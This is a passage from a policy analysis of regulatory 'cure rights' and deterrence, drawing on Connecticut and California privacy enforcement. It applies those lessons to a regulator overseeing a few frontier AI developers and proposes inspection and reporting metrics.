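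Encouragingly, some companies also improved parts of their policies that the notices had not mentioned. One company said the law did not yet apply to it but made the changes anyway because it hoped to grow large enough to be covered.

By April 2025 the office had sent more than two dozen notices in three sweeps of privacy policies, and nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply. Yet its *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) describes continuing to find glaring defects at other companies, including policies that had not been updated for years. The notices worked on the companies that received them but apparently did not prompt many others to fix their policies.

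The ticket seller TicketNetwork ignored its cure deadline and fixed its violations about 11 months late. Connecticut had notified it in November 2023 that its privacy policy was nearly unreadable and had broken links for exercising data rights. The company fixed these problems in December 2024 and paid $85,000 in the first settlement under the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA). The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) also explains that the office sent only two violation notices under the newer children's privacy rules and relied more on requests for information, because many of these problems were complex and not easily "fixed".

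### Why a cure rate says little about deterrence

Suppose 400 companies are breaking a law. The regulator finds 40 of them and sends notices, and 30 fix the problem in time. The cure rate is 75%, the same as California's, but 370 companies are still breaking the law.

A high cure rate can even result from weak deterrence. A company that deliberately puts off a cheap repair until somebody complains will probably make it quickly when the notice arrives. If every company did this, the cure rate could be 100% even though none complied before receiving a notice.

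To measure deterrence, a regulator has to know how many companies comply before it contacts them. The mill study could measure it because large mills reported their pollution every month, whether or not an inspector had visited. Neither California's 75% nor Connecticut's counts of notices show how many companies complied before the regulator contacted them.

### The case for and against a cure right

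The best argument for cure rights is that they get violations fixed faster. Regulators took more than five months on average to fine the paper mills after a violation, while most of the California businesses fixed their problems within 30 days. A company that knows it can escape punishment by fixing the violation has less reason to spend months contesting the notice. But a regulator can also order an immediate repair and decide on the fine later, so speed alone does not justify giving up the fine.

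Cure rights may also encourage disclosure if a company must disclose a breach to qualify. California and Connecticut gave the right to companies that the state had caught, so it gave companies no added reason to report their own breaches. Anthropic's proposed 30-day right to cure has the same weakness.

Warnings can also be fairer than immediate fines. If a rule is new or ambiguous, a company acting in good faith can break it without knowing. With a warning, the regulator can explain how it interprets the rule, while fining the company first would mostly punish it for guessing wrong. This argument applies to many AI evaluation rules. It has little force when the rule is clear, and it weakens once the regulator has published its interpretation.

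*Certainty of Punishment* cites studies in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance. One explanation is that small fines can displace a manager's own wish to obey the law. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* uses game theory to look for conditions in which companies and regulators can keep cooperating even though each is tempted to take advantage of the other. An automatic cure right leaves the regulator with no good way to respond when a company does take advantage.

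The main argument against cure rights is still that a company's first breach can go unpunished, so the company can leave the job of finding its mistakes to the government. Cure rights also take up the regulator's time. Connecticut's privacy section had six lawyers in early 2024, and every notice led to more work for them.

On balance, the evidence favors letting the regulator decide whether to offer a cure over giving every company a right to one. California moved from a right to cure to regulator discretion in 2023. Discretion gives companies less certainty, and a hostile regulator can refuse a cure to a company it dislikes. A statute could limit that risk by guaranteeing a penalty-free cure for technical breaches that the developer promptly reports, and requiring the regulator to decide all other cases under published criteria.

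### Applying this to a few large AI developers

The few frontier developers would watch one another at least as closely as paper mills do, so a fine on one would probably get the others' attention. But a $48,000 fine would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue, and nobody has tested whether the mill results hold for companies that large. A temporary hold on new releases might be a better deterrent, since a developer delayed by a few weeks can lose its lead over a rival.

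The lesson from Gujarat also changes for an AI regulator with five licensees, which can visit every company but must choose which servers, tests and releases to examine inside each one. It will know little about where the worst problems are, so it should probably direct most inspections at the greatest suspected risks and keep some random ones to find out what it is missing.

Escalating penalties are least suited to breaches that cause irreversible harm. The Texas refinery could leak, pay a fine, leak again and then install better equipment. A developer might lose its model's weights in its first breach, before there are any past violations for the regulator to consider.

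Suppose each of five developers neglects a security condition until it receives a notice, and each has an independent 2% chance of having its model weights stolen before then. The chance of at least one theft is about 10% (1 − 0.98^5), even if all five respond to their notices on time. For conditions like this one, the regulator should be able to fine a developer for the first breach, even if the developer later corrects it.

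### Data an AI regulator should publish

IAPP's *State of the states*, from an association of privacy professionals, quotes Connecticut state senator James Maroney on the value of the attorney general's annual reports. He said they show how the law works in practice and help legislators change it. An AI regulator could make its reports more useful by publishing these figures:

| Figure | What it would help to show |
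|---|---|
| Share of randomly chosen controls that fail an inspection | Whether developers comply without a warning |
| Who found each breach: the developer, the regulator or an outsider | Whether developers look for their own mistakes and report them |
| Days from the start of a breach to its discovery, notice and validated correction | How long the danger lasted |
| Share of corrections that fail validation | Whether developers fix problems or only say they have |
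| Share of breaches that recur from the same cause within two years | Whether corrections last |
| Penalties and cures granted, by severity and by who found the breach | Whether candor pays, and whether the regulator treats similar cases alike |

The random inspections matter most. Suppose the regulator checks 200 randomly chosen controls across all licensees each year and finds 40 broken in the first year and 16 in the second. That fall from 20% to 8% would be much better evidence of improvement than any cure rate, though it would not prove that penalties caused it.

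With so few licensees, readers could often guess which company a figure describes. The regulator should delay publishing details that would help an attacker until the developer has fixed the weakness, but should not withhold a figure merely because it embarrasses someone. It should also publish how many inspections it carries out each year, since the number of recorded breaches depends on this.
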